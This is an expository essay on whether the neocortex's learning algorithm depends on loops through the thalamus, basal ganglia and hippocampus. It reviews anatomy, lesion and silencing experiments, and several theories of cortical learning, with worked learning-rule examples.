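# Whether the learning algorithm of the neocortex can be understood apart from the thalamus, basal ganglia and hippocampus

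## The cortex, its three loops and what the question asks

The neocortex, or cortex for short, is the six-layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. It takes part in vision, hearing, language, planning and movement control, yet its tissue looks broadly similar across regions. Many researchers therefore suspect that the whole sheet runs one general learning algorithm. "Algorithm" here means the rules by which cortical circuits compute and change their connections with experience, as distinct from what they have learned.

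The cortex also exchanges signals with structures beneath and beside it. Three matter most for learning: the thalamus, a paired cluster of cell groups near the centre of the brain; the basal ganglia, a set of deep structures that help to control action; and the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form memories of events. A loop is a pathway that leaves the cortex, passes through another structure and returns. The learning algorithm may run entirely in the cortex, with the loops only supporting it, or some of its steps may take place in the loops. Anyone who wants to explain cortical learning, or to rebuild it in software, has to decide which of these is true.

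### Layers, columns and the idea of one repeated circuit

Anatomists number the cortical layers from 1 at the surface to 6 at the bottom. Pyramidal cells, the excitatory neurons that carry the cortex's output, make up roughly 70–80% of cortical neurons, according to the 2024 review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Most of the others are inhibitory cells that act locally. *Neocortical Lamination*, a review of neuron types and their evolution, sorts the output cells by target. Intratelencephalic cells, which occur in layers 2 to 6, connect only to other parts of the cortex and the basal ganglia. Pyramidal tract cells, in the lower part of layer 5, reach targets throughout the nervous system. Corticothalamic cells, in layer 6, project to the thalamus.

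The usual summary of how the cortex's layers connect, the "canonical microcircuit", begins and ends outside the cortex, in the thalamus. As *Expanding connectomics to the laminar level* describes it, the thalamus excites layer 4, layer 4 excites layers 2 and 3, these excite layers 5 and 6, and layers 5 and 6 project back to the thalamus.

An older candidate for the repeating unit is the column. In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle recorded from the touch-sensitive cortex of cats with electrodes and found that cells stacked above one another responded to similar stimuli. He later proposed that such columns are modules that perform the same computation everywhere in the cortex. In *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, Haueis and Margulies (2026) list three problems that remain after seventy years of work. First, stained tissue shows no boundaries between columns, and in one analysis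 90% of the synapses (connections between neurons) reached cells more than 100 micrometres outside the minicolumn, the narrowest proposed unit. Second, many areas respond in patterns that are not columnar. Third, columns vary between species and even between individuals. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked the columns that separate input from the two eyes. The canonical microcircuit avoids the first two problems because it describes connections between cell types and does not require boundaries around them. Haueis and Margulies consider it unresolved whether the microcircuit holds across all mammals.

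*The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas* reports that later work points away from a uniform cortex, which early cell counts had seemed to support. The early studies found 80–120 neurons in a cylinder of cortex 30 micrometres wide, across several areas and species, with the primary visual cortex of primates as the main exception at 270. Later studies found, for instance, that the dendrites (input branches) of layer 3 pyramidal cells in monkeys become larger and more complex from the primary visual cortex towards the front of the visual system. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, note that the canonical circuit comes from primary visual cortex, perhaps the most extreme case of cortical layering. Most other areas have less distinct layers, and some have no clear layer 4.

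These findings are stronger evidence against a uniform circuit than against a uniform algorithm. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of a series on the safety of brain-like artificial general intelligence, Steven Byrnes (2026) accepts that areas differ in layer thickness, cell shape and wiring, but compares these differences to settings. One learning algorithm can run in many places with different learning rates, inputs and errors to reduce. Byrnes adds that six-layered cortex grades smoothly into the older three-layered kind, which would be odd if the two ran unrelated algorithms. This argument rests on plausibility, not measurement. Even if it is right, it does not settle where the algorithm is located, because every patch of cortex could depend on the same loops in the same way.

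### From cortex to thalamus and back

S. Murray Sherman argues in *Thalamocortical Circuitry Matters* that only the smaller part of the thalamus relays signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex. Textbooks long described the thalamus as just such a relay.

Sherman's account rests on a distinction between drivers and modulators. A driver is an input strong enough to make a thalamic cell fire, and it carries the message that the cell passes on. A modulator changes how the cell responds. The clearest case is the lateral geniculate nucleus, the thalamic station for vision. Its cells respond to small spots of light seen by one eye, as retinal cells do, whereas the layer 6 cortical cells that also project to it respond to both eyes and to edges at particular angles. The retina must therefore supply the message, even though drivers form only 2–5% of the synapses on thalamic relay cells and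 layer 6 of the cortex forms 30–50%. The layer 6 input can shift a cell between two modes of firing. In burst mode, the cell fires a brief volley that registers strongly in the cortex but poorly reflects the size of the input. In tonic mode, its firing rate follows the input more closely.

Thalamic nuclei fall into two kinds, depending on where their drivers come from. First-order nuclei, such as the lateral geniculate, get their drivers from the senses or other sources below the cortex. Higher-order nuclei, which make up most of the thalamus by volume, get theirs mainly from layer 5 of the cortex. They include the pulvinar, which serves vision, and the mediodorsal nucleus, which connects with the frontal lobe.

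A signal on the higher-order route starts in a layer 5 cell, for example in the primary visual cortex. It travels down the cell's axon to the pulvinar and makes a cell there fire, which excites the secondary visual cortex. The two cortical areas also have a direct connection, so they communicate by two routes. Sherman says nobody yet knows how the messages on the two routes differ, or why one route runs through the thalamus.

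The layer 5 axons that reach the thalamus also branch to motor centres in the brainstem, so the thalamus receives an exact copy of what may be a movement command. Sherman hypothesizes that the cortex could use this copy to predict the sensory effects of the movement. The loop would then help make predictions, which many theories of cortical learning treat as central. Sherman adds that the hypothesis does not easily explain why some layer 5 axons bypass the thalamus, and that it may be wrong.

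The word "loop" slightly oversimplifies the anatomy. A signal that leaves one visual area and re-enters the cortex at another has not returned to its starting point. Rockland (2021), in *A Closer Look at Corticothalamic “Loops”*, treats the term as a convenient name for pathways that are much more complex in space and time than it suggests.

### From cortex to basal ganglia, thalamus and cortex

The basal ganglia loop has more stages, and most of its cells inhibit their targets. The chapter *Basal ganglia* of the online textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* traces the loop from nearly every part of the cortex, whose cells excite the striatum, the input structure of the basal ganglia. Striatal cells inhibit two output nuclei, the internal globus pallidus and the substantia nigra pars reticulata. At rest, these nuclei fire constantly and inhibit their own targets, including parts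 of the thalamus. When the striatum inhibits the output nuclei, it frees the thalamus from their inhibition, so the thalamus can excite the frontal cortex. This process is called disinhibition, and the excitation that drives the thalamus has to come from elsewhere.

That is the direct pathway. On the indirect pathway, the striatal signal first passes through the external globus pallidus. This extra inhibitory step reverses the effect, so activity on this pathway strengthens the brake. Both pathways are usually active together during a movement, and their balance determines how far the brake is released. The route also narrows, from about 2.8 million striatal neurons in each hemisphere of the rat to roughly 30,000 output neurons.

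The chemical messenger dopamine governs how the connections from cortex to striatum change with experience. Dopamine cells fire in a burst when an outcome is better than the animal expected and pause when it is worse, so their activity signals a reward prediction error. A burst strengthens recently active connections onto direct-pathway cells and weakens those onto indirect-pathway cells, and a pause does the reverse. As a result, the animal repeats actions that led to bursts and stops taking those that led to pauses.

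Lasting change of this kind is called plasticity, and a structure can be plastic without carrying out part of a general learning algorithm. Byrnes gives the example of a connection in the rodent brain that strengthens each time the animal wins a fight, making the animal more aggressive. This connection does little more than count wins. The striatum is a stronger candidate because it has a vast number of adjustable connections and a signal that can train them.

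Foster, Barry and colleagues (2021), in *The mouse cortico–basal ganglia–thalamic network*, traced this circuit through every stage in mice and found that it forms a closed loop. It contains six parallel subnetworks, each of which returns to the cortical cells that project to the striatum. Basal ganglia output also goes to motor networks in the brainstem, so an animal can act on what the striatum has learned without sending anything back to the cortex.

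### From cortex to hippocampus and back

Signals from many cortical areas converge on the entorhinal cortex, a strip of tissue next to the hippocampus that serves as its main gateway. *Hippocampal architecture viewed through the eyes of methodological development* (Zhao and Palomero-Gallagher, 2025) describes a long route inward, in which entorhinal layer 2 excites the granule cells of the dentate gyrus, these excite a region called CA3, and CA3 excites a region called CA1. CA3 cells also connect extensively with one another. A shorter route runs from entorhinal layer 3 straight to CA1. Much of this picture comes from rodents and monkeys because researchers have little direct access to living human tissue.

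From CA1 the signal passes to the neighbouring subiculum and then to the deep layers of the entorhinal cortex, which send it to the neocortex. Tsoi, Öncül and colleagues (2022), in *Telencephalic outputs from the medial entorhinal cortex are copied directly to the hippocampus*, found that in mice the deep entorhinal cells that project to the neocortex also send branches back to CA1. The hippocampus therefore receives a copy of the signal that its own output helped to produce. When the team labelled individual cells with genetic barcodes, about 99% of the barcodes found in the neocortex were also found in the hippocampus.

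Whether this loop leaves the cortex depends on how "cortex" is defined. The hippocampus has three layers and belongs to the archicortex, an evolutionarily older part of the cortical sheet. Byrnes counts it as cortex in the broad sense. It is outside the six-layered neocortex, but this distinction matters less to someone who believes that three-layered and six-layered tissue run versions of one algorithm.

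### Being active, learning and behaving

People who say that the cortex "needs" one of these structures may mean that cortical cells fall silent or fire abnormally without it. They may instead mean that the cells stay active but their connections no longer change in a useful way, or that the animal can no longer do a task.

People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. A cortex without its normal drive will learn little, but that may reflect its activity rather than its learning rule. An animal with damaged basal ganglia may fail at a task that its cortex has learned, because the damage also disturbs the route from the basal ganglia to the brainstem. Conversely, an animal that performs normally without a piece of cortex may be relying on other structures, in which case its success is not evidence of how that piece learns when it is present.

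### Supply, teaching and computing roles

A loop can make three kinds of contribution, each with different consequences for someone rebuilding the learning algorithm. To distinguish them, let *w* be the strength of a connection in the cortex, *x* the activity that arrives at it and *y* the activity of the receiving cell. A rule that is complete within the cortex has the form Δ*w* = F(*x*, *y*), so the change in strength depends only on what is present at the connection.

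A loop has a supply role if it brings input to the cortex or keeps the cortex active, and another source could in principle do the same. Such a loop affects the values of *x* and *y* but not F. Someone rebuilding the algorithm can replace it with a stream of data and a suitable level of background activity.

In a teaching role, the loop sends a signal that determines when the cortex learns or what it learns. Similarly, a student does all the reasoning in an exam but needs the examiner's marks to know which answers to revise. The rule becomes Δ*w* = F(*x*, *y*, *m*), where *m* is the outside signal. A builder has to specify what *m* conveys, when it arrives and which connections it reaches, but does not have to copy the structure that produces it.

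A loop has a computing role if it carries out a step of the learning algorithm. Suppose two clerks share long multiplications, one multiplying the digits and the other keeping track of the carries. A manual based only on the first clerk's work would give wrong answers. In the notation, the cortex sends *y* out, the loop transforms it into G(*y*), and the cortical rule depends on the result. The builder must now specify G and, if the connections inside the loop also change with experience, the rule for changing them.

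Teaching is harder to distinguish from computing when the teaching signal is hard to produce. A reward signal that a programmer can write in one line is a teaching signal. But if the right value of *m* depends on a long and partly learned transformation of what the cortex has just done, most of the computation goes into producing *m*, and calling *m* a signal obscures this. One loop may also have several roles. The first-order thalamus could supply input while the higher-order thalamus computes, and dopamine could teach the striatum while the striatum computes something for the cortex.

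The answer determines how much a reconstruction has to contain. If the loops only supply the cortex with inputs and teaching signals, researchers can study a single algorithm in the cortex alone, along with a list of its inputs. If the loops also compute, researchers have to describe several interacting systems and the timing between them, and a model of the cortex could be accurate in every detail and still fail to learn. Byrnes already looks partly beyond the cortex, describing the thalamus as partly a component of the cortical learning algorithm and listing the striatum among the parts that someone would have to reverse-engineer. Byrnes still expects the job to be simpler than the brain's complexity suggests.

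### What silencing and lesions cannot separate

If removing a loop makes learning fail, the loop matters, but the failure doesn't show which of the three roles it plays, because learning should fail in all three cases. Without supply the cortex has nothing to learn from, without teaching it has no guide to what should change, and without an outside computing step it cannot complete the learning procedure.

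Recovery is no easier to interpret. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how the neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky and colleagues used a drug to shut off part of the motor cortex in rats that had learned a lever-pressing task, after which the rats could no longer do it. After accidentally damaging that region in one animal, Ölveczky destroyed it completely, and ten days later, without practice, the rat pressed the lever correctly. Sudden silencing had apparently disrupted other circuits that could support the task without the region once they had time to recover.

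*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with an experiment in mice. The paper calls an area instructive if it provides information or computation that a task uses, and permissive if it only keeps other areas working. Mice learned to report faint visual patterns, and the team used light to silence the primary visual cortex on a third of the trials. Performance dropped sharply on those trials. The team then silenced the area throughout every session for six days, and by the first full day the mice had largely recovered. When the team went back to intermittent silencing, the deficit returned. If the area were permissive, silencing it should have stopped mattering once the rest of the brain had adjusted, so the team concludes that mice normally rely on this area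 and can switch to another route when it is unavailable.

The design improves on a single lesion, but the light reduced firing in the area by only about 76%, so the remaining activity could have helped the recovery. The experiment also answers a narrower question than the one about loops. The mice had already learned the task, so it tested performance rather than learning. And "instructive" covers both structures that deliver essential sensory information and structures that compute with it, so the label doesn't distinguish between these roles.

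Lesions pose a further problem when structures form loops, because a lesion at one point can damage the whole loop. When Quintana and colleagues destroyed the visual cortex in other mice, many cells in the visual thalamus on the same side died too. Silencing avoids this, but *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, notes that it can spread beyond its target and exaggerate the deficit, or miss part of the target and hide one.

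Better tools would not remove the problem, as a test on a fully understood machine illustrates. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip that ran three video games. They disabled its transistors one at a time, with perfect precision and no side effects. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped the chip from loading any of the games, while disabling any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Disabling some transistors disrupted only one game. These results do not show how the chip adds two numbers or what any transistor contributes to the sum, and a part that supplies power can be classed as "essential" along with a part that does arithmetic.

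To tell these roles apart, an experimenter has to replace the missing signal. If ordinary input from another source or a steady background drive restores learning, the loop had a supply role. If learning returns only when the substitute signal arrives at the right moments or carries the right error, the loop had a teaching role. If learning returns only when the substitute reproduces the loop's transformation of cortical activity, the case for a computing role is strong.

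## Theories of cortical learning with and without the thalamus

An experimenter who wants to replace a missing signal needs a hypothesis about what it carries. Theories of cortical learning supply these hypotheses because each one specifies what makes a connection change and where the necessary information comes from. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* (Bennett, 2020) names four leading frameworks for the circuit of the sensory cortex and notes that all four treat predicting sensory input as the circuit's purpose. Theorists disagree more about what happens when a prediction fails and whether the thalamus takes part.

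Most theories of cortical learning are attempts to explain credit assignment, which is how the brain works out which of its many connections should change, and in which direction, to reduce an error. Artificial neural networks do this with backpropagation, which compares the network's output with a target, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the difference. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that neurons have no means of sending error signals backwards along the connections that carried the activity forwards. A theory that the cortex uses something like backpropagation therefore has to explain how a neuron could get the same information from ordinary neural activity.

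### Learning rules that stay inside the cortex

Predictive coding, in the form that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard gave it in 1999, assigns predictions and errors to different cells. A higher visual area sends a prediction down to a lower one. Error cells in the lower area subtract this prediction from the activity that has arrived there and send the remainder up. Let *I* be the input, *r* the activity of the cells that interpret it, and *U* the strengths of the connections that turn *r* into a prediction. In simplified form, the error is

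*e* = *I* − *Ur*

and the network changes *r* and *U* to reduce the total

*E* = |*I* − *Ur*|²/σ² + |*r* − *r*ₜd|²/σₜd²

Here *r*ₜd is the next area up's prediction of *r*, and the two σ² terms set the relative weights of the input and that prediction. Perception corresponds to fast changes in the activity *r*, and learning to slow changes in the connections *U*, in proportion to *e* times *r*. If the prediction is 0.5, the input is 0.7, *r* is 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.1, then the error is 0.2 and the connection grows by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016, which brings the next prediction slightly closer to 0.7.

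Predictive coding's learning rule operates entirely within the cortex, and the thalamus only delivers the initial input. The theory requires cortical cells whose firing signals the mismatch between prediction and input. O'Reilly, Russin and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar*, argue that researchers have looked for such cells many times without finding unambiguous evidence. They add that a cell cannot fire at a negative rate, so the cortex would need one population for inputs that exceed the prediction and another for inputs that fall short of it. Cortical responses to expected stimuli are weaker, as predictive coding implies, but fatigue in recently active cells could have the same effect. O'Reilly and colleagues concede that some versions of predictive coding avoid several of these objections, though they suspect that the framework is so flexible that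 it is hard to refute.

João Sacramento and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the error sits in one part of a cell instead of in a separate cell. A pyramidal neuron has basal dendrites near its body, which receive input from lower areas, and apical dendrites that reach towards the cortical surface, which receive feedback from higher areas. In their model, local inhibitory cells learn to cancel the feedback that normally arrives. When a target pushes the higher area into an unexpected state, the cancellation is incomplete, and the voltage left over in the apical dendrite represents the error. It changes the firing of the whole cell. Each basal connection then changes according to

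Δ*w* = ε · *x* · (*y*_cell − *y*_basal)

where ε is the learning rate, *x* is the incoming activity, *y*_cell is how strongly the cell fires and *y*_basal is how strongly it would fire on its basal input alone. With ε = 0.1, *x* = 0.8 and values of 0.7 and 0.5, the change is again 0.016. When the feedback is weak, changes of this kind approximate those that backpropagation would make.

The rule needs only quantities that a single cell could hold, so it too requires nothing outside the cortex. Evidence that apical dendrites carry no error signal, or that the inhibitory cells do not adjust to cancel predictable feedback, would count against it. But the model also needs a target at the top of the hierarchy, and the rule does not specify its source. If the target arrived through the thalamus, the thalamus would have a teaching role even though every change in the cortex followed a local rule.

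The first version of the Thousand Brains Theory does not use errors or targets. Jeff Hawkins and colleagues developed it from Mountcastle's idea of a repeating column, and *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) reviews and extends it. Each column receives a sensed feature and information about how its sensor is moving. In a column that serves one fingertip, cells in layer 4 represent the edge or surface under the finger, and cells in layer 6 represent the finger's location on the object, much as grid cells near the hippocampus represent an animal's location in a room. When the finger moves, the movement signal updates the location. Connections between the two layers strengthen when a feature and a location are active together. This is a Hebbian rule, whose simplest form is Δ*w* = ε · *x* · *y*. Layer 3 combines successive features into a stable representation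 of the whole object, and long connections between columns let them jointly identify an object when each receives input from only part of it.

Here the thalamus again only supplies input. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that this version left out the pathways through the thalamus and did not explain how a column copes when the sensor or the object rotates. The first theory located all the learning in the cortex partly because it had not yet dealt with rotation, and its originators later used the thalamus to solve that problem.

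### A thalamic blackboard for each area

In *On the computational architecture of the neocortex* (1991), the mathematician David Mumford proposed that each cortical area computes together with its own thalamic nucleus, to which it has point-to-point connections in both directions. He wrote that the thalamus is geometrically like a seventh cortical layer at the end of a long loop.

In this proposal, an area of cortex contains many "experts", groups of cells that have learned to recognize particular patterns. When a scene is noisy, the experts send conflicting guesses to the thalamus. The dendrites of each relay cell there add up the guesses, and those with the most support win. Nearby inhibitory cells allow the experts to reduce support for a guess as well. The thalamus sends the result back to the middle layers of the cortex, where it arrives like new sensory input, and the experts guess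 again. Mumford called the thalamus an "active blackboard" because whatever the cortex writes there fades within a fraction of a second. Relay cells do not excite one another, so they cannot sustain a pattern by themselves.

The motor system gives a second example. The motor cortex sends a rough command to its thalamic nucleus and towards the spinal cord. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that refines movement, computes which muscles should pull, how hard and for how long, and sends the result to the same nucleus. The cortex then receives a version that combines both.

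Mumford's main evidence was the size of the pathway from cortex to thalamus. In the part of the cat's visual thalamus for which he had figures, about 100,000 axons arrive from the retina and about 300,000 relay cells project to the cortex, but about 4 million axons come back from the cortex. Mumford thought this was far too many for a pathway that only selects which signals to let through. The size of the pathway is weaker evidence than it appears, because a large number of axons need not carry a detailed message, as Sherman's work on drivers and modulators shows.

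In Mumford's theory, the thalamus computes an interpretation of the present scene. The experts acquire their knowledge in the cortex, and Mumford gives no rule for how their connections change. Moving the vote out of the thalamus would not be difficult, because cortical cells also add up inputs, and a programmer could replace the blackboard with a shared block of memory that erases itself. The move would sacrifice an anatomical convenience, a compact place where signals from many scattered groups of cells can converge.

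As a direct test, Mumford suggested showing an animal a bar with a blurred patch in the middle and recording from the visual thalamus in steps of 5 or 10 milliseconds. At first, cells whose receptive fields cover the patch should respond less than they would to a complete bar. Within about 50 milliseconds, as feedback arrives from the cortex, their response should rise to match it. If it never did, the cortex would not be writing its interpretation on this nucleus. He also predicted that in the higher-order thalamus, cells in the part of the pulvinar linked to the secondary visual cortex would mark object boundaries, however faint these were in the image.

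In a 1992 sequel, Mumford proposed a different role for the direct connections between cortical areas. Higher areas send down a reconstruction of what the lower area should contain, and lower areas send back the features that the reconstruction fails to account for. Rao and Ballard later put this exchange into equations. By 1992, Mumford had therefore described both a thalamic vote and a cortical prediction error, as separate processes in separate loops.

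### Predictions and outcomes on the pulvinar

Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, proposes that the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, first represents a prediction and then what actually happened, and that the change from one to the other trains the cortex. O'Reilly and colleagues set out the full theory, and *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) restates it.

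The two displays depend on two inputs to the same thalamic cells. One input produces the prediction and comes from layer 6 of many higher cortical areas, through numerous connections of ordinary strength. The other comes from layer 5 cells in a lower area, through a few unusually strong connections, perhaps only one to six per thalamic cell. These layer 5 cells fire in bursts. While they are silent between bursts, the pulvinar reflects the prediction. Each burst then overwrites the prediction with a nearly exact copy of activity in the lower area. For example, the primary visual cortex provides the outcome for predictions made by the secondary visual cortex.

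The pulvinar sends the prediction and then the outcome back to the areas that made the prediction. The error exists only as the change in activity over time, so the pulvinar does not subtract one pattern from the other, and no cell has to fire in proportion to the error. In the 2026 version, one cycle of prediction and outcome takes roughly 200 milliseconds. In the earlier version it took about 100, with some 75 for the prediction and 25 for the outcome, but O'Reilly and colleagues always expected the timing to be flexible. An unexpected event should trigger a burst and restart the cycle, while a run of correctly predicted events may produce weak bursts or none.

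The learning rule compares the two phases at each connection. The documentation of the laboratory's learning software on go.dev (2022) gives its most abstract form, which with a learning rate added reads

Δ*w* = ε · (*x*⁺*y*⁺ − *x*⁻*y*⁻)

where *x* is the activity of the sending cell, *y* is that of the receiving cell, and the plus and minus signs mark the outcome and prediction phases. If the sending cell is equally active in both phases, this becomes

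Δ*w* = ε · *x* · (*y*_outcome − *y*_prediction)

If ε = 0.1, *x* = 0.8, and the receiving cell's activity rises from 0.5 during the prediction to 0.7 during the outcome, then Δ*w* = 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016, and the connection strengthens. If activity instead falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the connection weakens by the same amount. If activity stays at 0.7, the connection does not change, whereas the simple Hebbian rule would strengthen it by 0.056 just because both cells are active.

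The rule must also work for cells that never receive the outcome directly. Suppose a sensory cell excites a hidden cell, which excites a prediction cell, which excites the hidden cell in return. During the prediction phase, the hidden cell's activity settles at 0.5. The outcome then drives the prediction cell harder, and some of the extra activity reaches the hidden cell through the return connection, raising its activity to 0.7. The connection from the sensory cell to the hidden cell therefore grows by the 0.016 just calculated. A hidden cell with no influence on the prediction would usually get no such return signal, so its connections would not change. The ordinary two-way connections of the cortex thus carry out credit assignment, and the resulting changes approximate those of backpropagation, most closely when the connections in the two directions have similar strengths.

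A synapse also needs a way to compare the present with the recent past. O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes respond to the same calcium-driven signal at different speeds. The faster one, CaMKII, mostly reflects the outcome and strengthens the synapse. The slower one, DAPK1, still reflects the prediction and weakens it. If the enzymes do differ in speed this way, their competition yields the difference between the prediction and outcome phases. O'Reilly cites a 2026 experiment he co-authored with Jang and colleagues, in which the order of low and high activity determined whether synapses strengthened or weakened.

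#### What the pulvinar contributes

In this theory, the pulvinar mainly provides a teaching signal to the cortex, where most of the learning takes place. The learning rule contains only the activity of two cortical cells at two moments. Input from the thalamus makes the second moment informative, but the content of the outcome and the timing of the bursts both come from layer 5 of the cortex.

The thalamus also contains connections that must learn, which run from layer 6 onto pulvinar cells. Early in life, these connections must learn to translate the developing activity of higher areas into the pattern that the lower area's bursts impose, because the two can be compared only if they use the same code. In the notation introduced earlier, this translation is a transformation G(*y*) with its own adjustable connections. A reconstruction of the cortex that added only a timed error signal would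 therefore omit these connections and the learning that occurs in them.

A programmer could still implement this step without a separate structure, by storing a prediction, waiting for the next input and then applying the rule. The translation then becomes the last layer of an ordinary predictive network. The argument for the thalamus is that living cortex would perform this step poorly. Cells in the upper layers constantly receive the current input, so a prediction made there could just copy it. The layer 6 cells respond with a delay, which prevents this copying. Pulvinar cells have almost no connections with one another, so they reproduce the outcome without mixing it with anything else. A software reconstruction has to preserve these conditions, particularly the separation between the prediction and the current input, but it could do so inside a model of the cortex.

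In this theory, the thalamus's role in learning differs between cortical areas. The inputs to first-order nuclei such as the lateral geniculate do not alternate between bursts and pauses, so O'Reilly and colleagues conclude that these nuclei cannot directly support this kind of learning. They suggest that primary sensory areas learn mostly by Hebbian rules, with some indirect help from error signals that reach them from the pulvinar.

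#### What would refute it

The assumption most open to challenge is that layer 6 can make pulvinar cells fire. Most researchers, including Bennett, classify the layer 6 input as a modulator, which could not make the cells fire by itself. If this is correct, the pulvinar would carry no prediction during the first half of the cycle, between bursts.

O'Reilly and colleagues reply that pulvinar cells in awake animals fire continuously, which brief bursts from layer 5 could not explain. This is a fair point, but it does not show that layer 6 is the source, because different layer 5 cells might burst at different times and parts of the pulvinar also receive input from below the cortex. Hawkins and colleagues cite recent evidence that cells in the deepest part of layer 6 can act as drivers in the higher-order thalamus. This makes it more plausible that layer 6 drives the pulvinar, but O'Reilly's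 theory requires the main layer 6 projection to do so.

O'Reilly and colleagues make three predictions and would accept the failure of any of them as a refutation. Preventing layer 5 cells from bursting early in development should impair learning, and so should preventing the layer 6 connections onto the pulvinar from changing during the same period. The third prediction is that a connection should strengthen when its two cells are more active in the outcome phase than in the prediction phase, weaken when they are less active, and remain stable when their activity does not change. They consider this the most important test, but it applies equally to other theories that use differences over time, so a positive result would support the learning rule without showing that the pulvinar provides the two phases.

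They give less weight to experiments that silence the pulvinar, because silencing it disturbs cortical activity and attention along with any teaching signal. They also expect most basic visual learning to happen very early, so an experiment on adult animals could find no effect without refuting the theory. Both cautions are reasonable, but they leave fewer experiments that could count against the theory.

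### Relay cells that rotate their inputs

In the second version of the Thousand Brains Theory, revised in August 2026, Hawkins and colleagues give the thalamus a different task, which is to correct for rotation. If a reader tilts their head by 20 degrees, the letters on the retina tilt too, yet the reader still recognizes them. They infer that the brain rotates the input somewhere between the retina and the column's stored model, so that features arrive in the object's frame of reference rather than the eye's. The direction of each eye movement needs the same correction, or the column will lose track of where on the object the eye is pointed. Because different patches of skin can turn independently, Hawkins and colleagues propose that each column has its own correction.

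They suggest that relay cells do this by switching between inputs. In their illustration, seven retinal cells feed seven relay cells. A vertical line activates retinal cells 2, 4 and 7, and the relay cells with the same numbers pass the pattern on. When the eye rotates by 60 degrees, the line falls on a different set of retinal cells. Each relay cell except the central one, which never has to switch, now responds to a different input, so relay cells 2, 4 and 7 stay active and the cortex receives the same pattern. Signals from the deepest part of layer 6, where the column represents the object's orientation, select the inputs, and signals from below the cortex can indicate that the head has tilted.

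The thalamus has to perform a more complex calculation for higher cortical areas. When the cortex learns that a cup has a logo on it, one column represents the logo and another represents the cup. The cup column also has to store the logo's orientation relative to the cup. Hawkins and colleagues propose that a higher-order thalamic nucleus receives the orientations of both objects and calculates the difference, but they do not yet have a detailed account of how it does this.

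In this theory, the thalamus computes as well as relays. The cortex sends it an orientation, the thalamus uses that orientation to rotate the next input, and the cortical column learns from the result. Without the rotation, a column would have to learn each object again at every angle. The thalamus may learn how to rotate inputs through Hebbian plasticity. If the same relay cells stay active while the head tilts, they can form connections with whichever retinal cells become active.

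However, the theory itself shows that the cortex could perform this step instead of the thalamus. A column's motor commands start in the object's frame and must be converted back to the body's frame before they leave. These commands do not pass through the thalamus on their way to the motor centres, so Hawkins and colleagues assign this reverse rotation to layer 5 of the cortex. If cortical cells can rotate outgoing signals, they could in principle rotate incoming ones too. Placing the step in the thalamus has one advantage, since a correction learned once would apply to every object. Hawkins and colleagues connect this with the finding that people wearing glasses that invert their vision adapt within about a week. A software module placed before the columns would have the same advantage, wherever the brain performs the step.

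The evidence so far is suggestive. Some relay cells receive input from several retinal cells, which the switching mechanism requires. In a 1999 study of monkeys, some neurons in the primary visual cortex kept their preferred edge orientation when the experimenters tilted the animal. Hawkins and colleagues take this to mean the correction happens before the signal reaches the cortex, but circuits within the primary visual cortex could also make the correction.

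Hawkins and colleagues propose more specific tests. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge only when it belongs to a particular side of an object. Such a cell should keep responding when a familiar object rotates, but stop when a plain grating rotates by the same amount. Most relay cells should also have several driving inputs, only one of which works at a time, though Hawkins and colleagues admit that neurons do not normally behave like this. If relay cells do switch between inputs, the spot of light that best excites a given cell should move across the retina as the object or the head turns, which would be a more direct test.

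### Cortical areas as attention heads

Arno Granier and Walter Senn of the University of Bern start from a machine-learning method. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, use self-attention to interpret each item in a sequence in the light of the others. The word "bank", for instance, needs a different representation beside "river" than beside "investment". For each item *i*, the network calculates a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. It compares the query of one item with the keys of all the items and uses the results to weight their values:

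ṽᵢ = Σⱼ κ(*k*ⱼ, *q*ᵢ) · *v*ⱼ

where κ measures the match. If "bank" matches "river" with a weight of 0.75 and itself with 0.25, its new representation is three parts "river" to one part "bank". A transformer runs many such operations side by side, called heads, and adds up their outputs.

*Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits* (Granier and Senn, 2025) treats each cortical area as one attention head. In this model, a thalamic nucleus holds the items and sends them to several areas. Within each area, cells in the upper layers compare queries with keys, and their activity controls how strongly layer 5 cells pass on the values. Other layer 5 cells pool the results and send them to a second, higher-order nucleus, which adds up the areas' contributions. The usual way of calculating the weights in transformers seems hard for neurons to carry out, so Granier and Senn use a simpler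 version in which inhibitory cells divide each response by the total activity nearby.

They check whether the numbers are plausible for the whisker area of the mouse cortex, which has 33 large columns, each with room for about 33 small columns of about 100 neurons. This area of roughly 100,000 neurons could then process 33 items at once, and the whole mouse cortex would have room for about 100 heads. The arrangement is inefficient, because the number of small columns grows with the square of the number of items, and many of them have to hold copies of the same connection strengths.

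In Granier and Senn's model, the thalamus both supplies the items and computes the sum. The sum itself would be easy to move, since transformers compute it without anything that resembles a thalamus, but learning also depends on connections in the thalamus. The connections that produce queries, keys and values are in the cortex, while those that combine the heads, *W*_O, are on the thalamic cells. Granier and Senn calculate how each set should change to reduce the error *e* between the combined output and a target, such as the next word or what the eye will see after its next movement. The thalamic connections change in proportion to *e* times the cortical output. The cortical connections need an error that has passed back through *W*_O, so they cannot learn correctly without information about the thalamic connections. Moving the sum into the cortex would therefore mean moving the thalamic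 connections and their error signal too.

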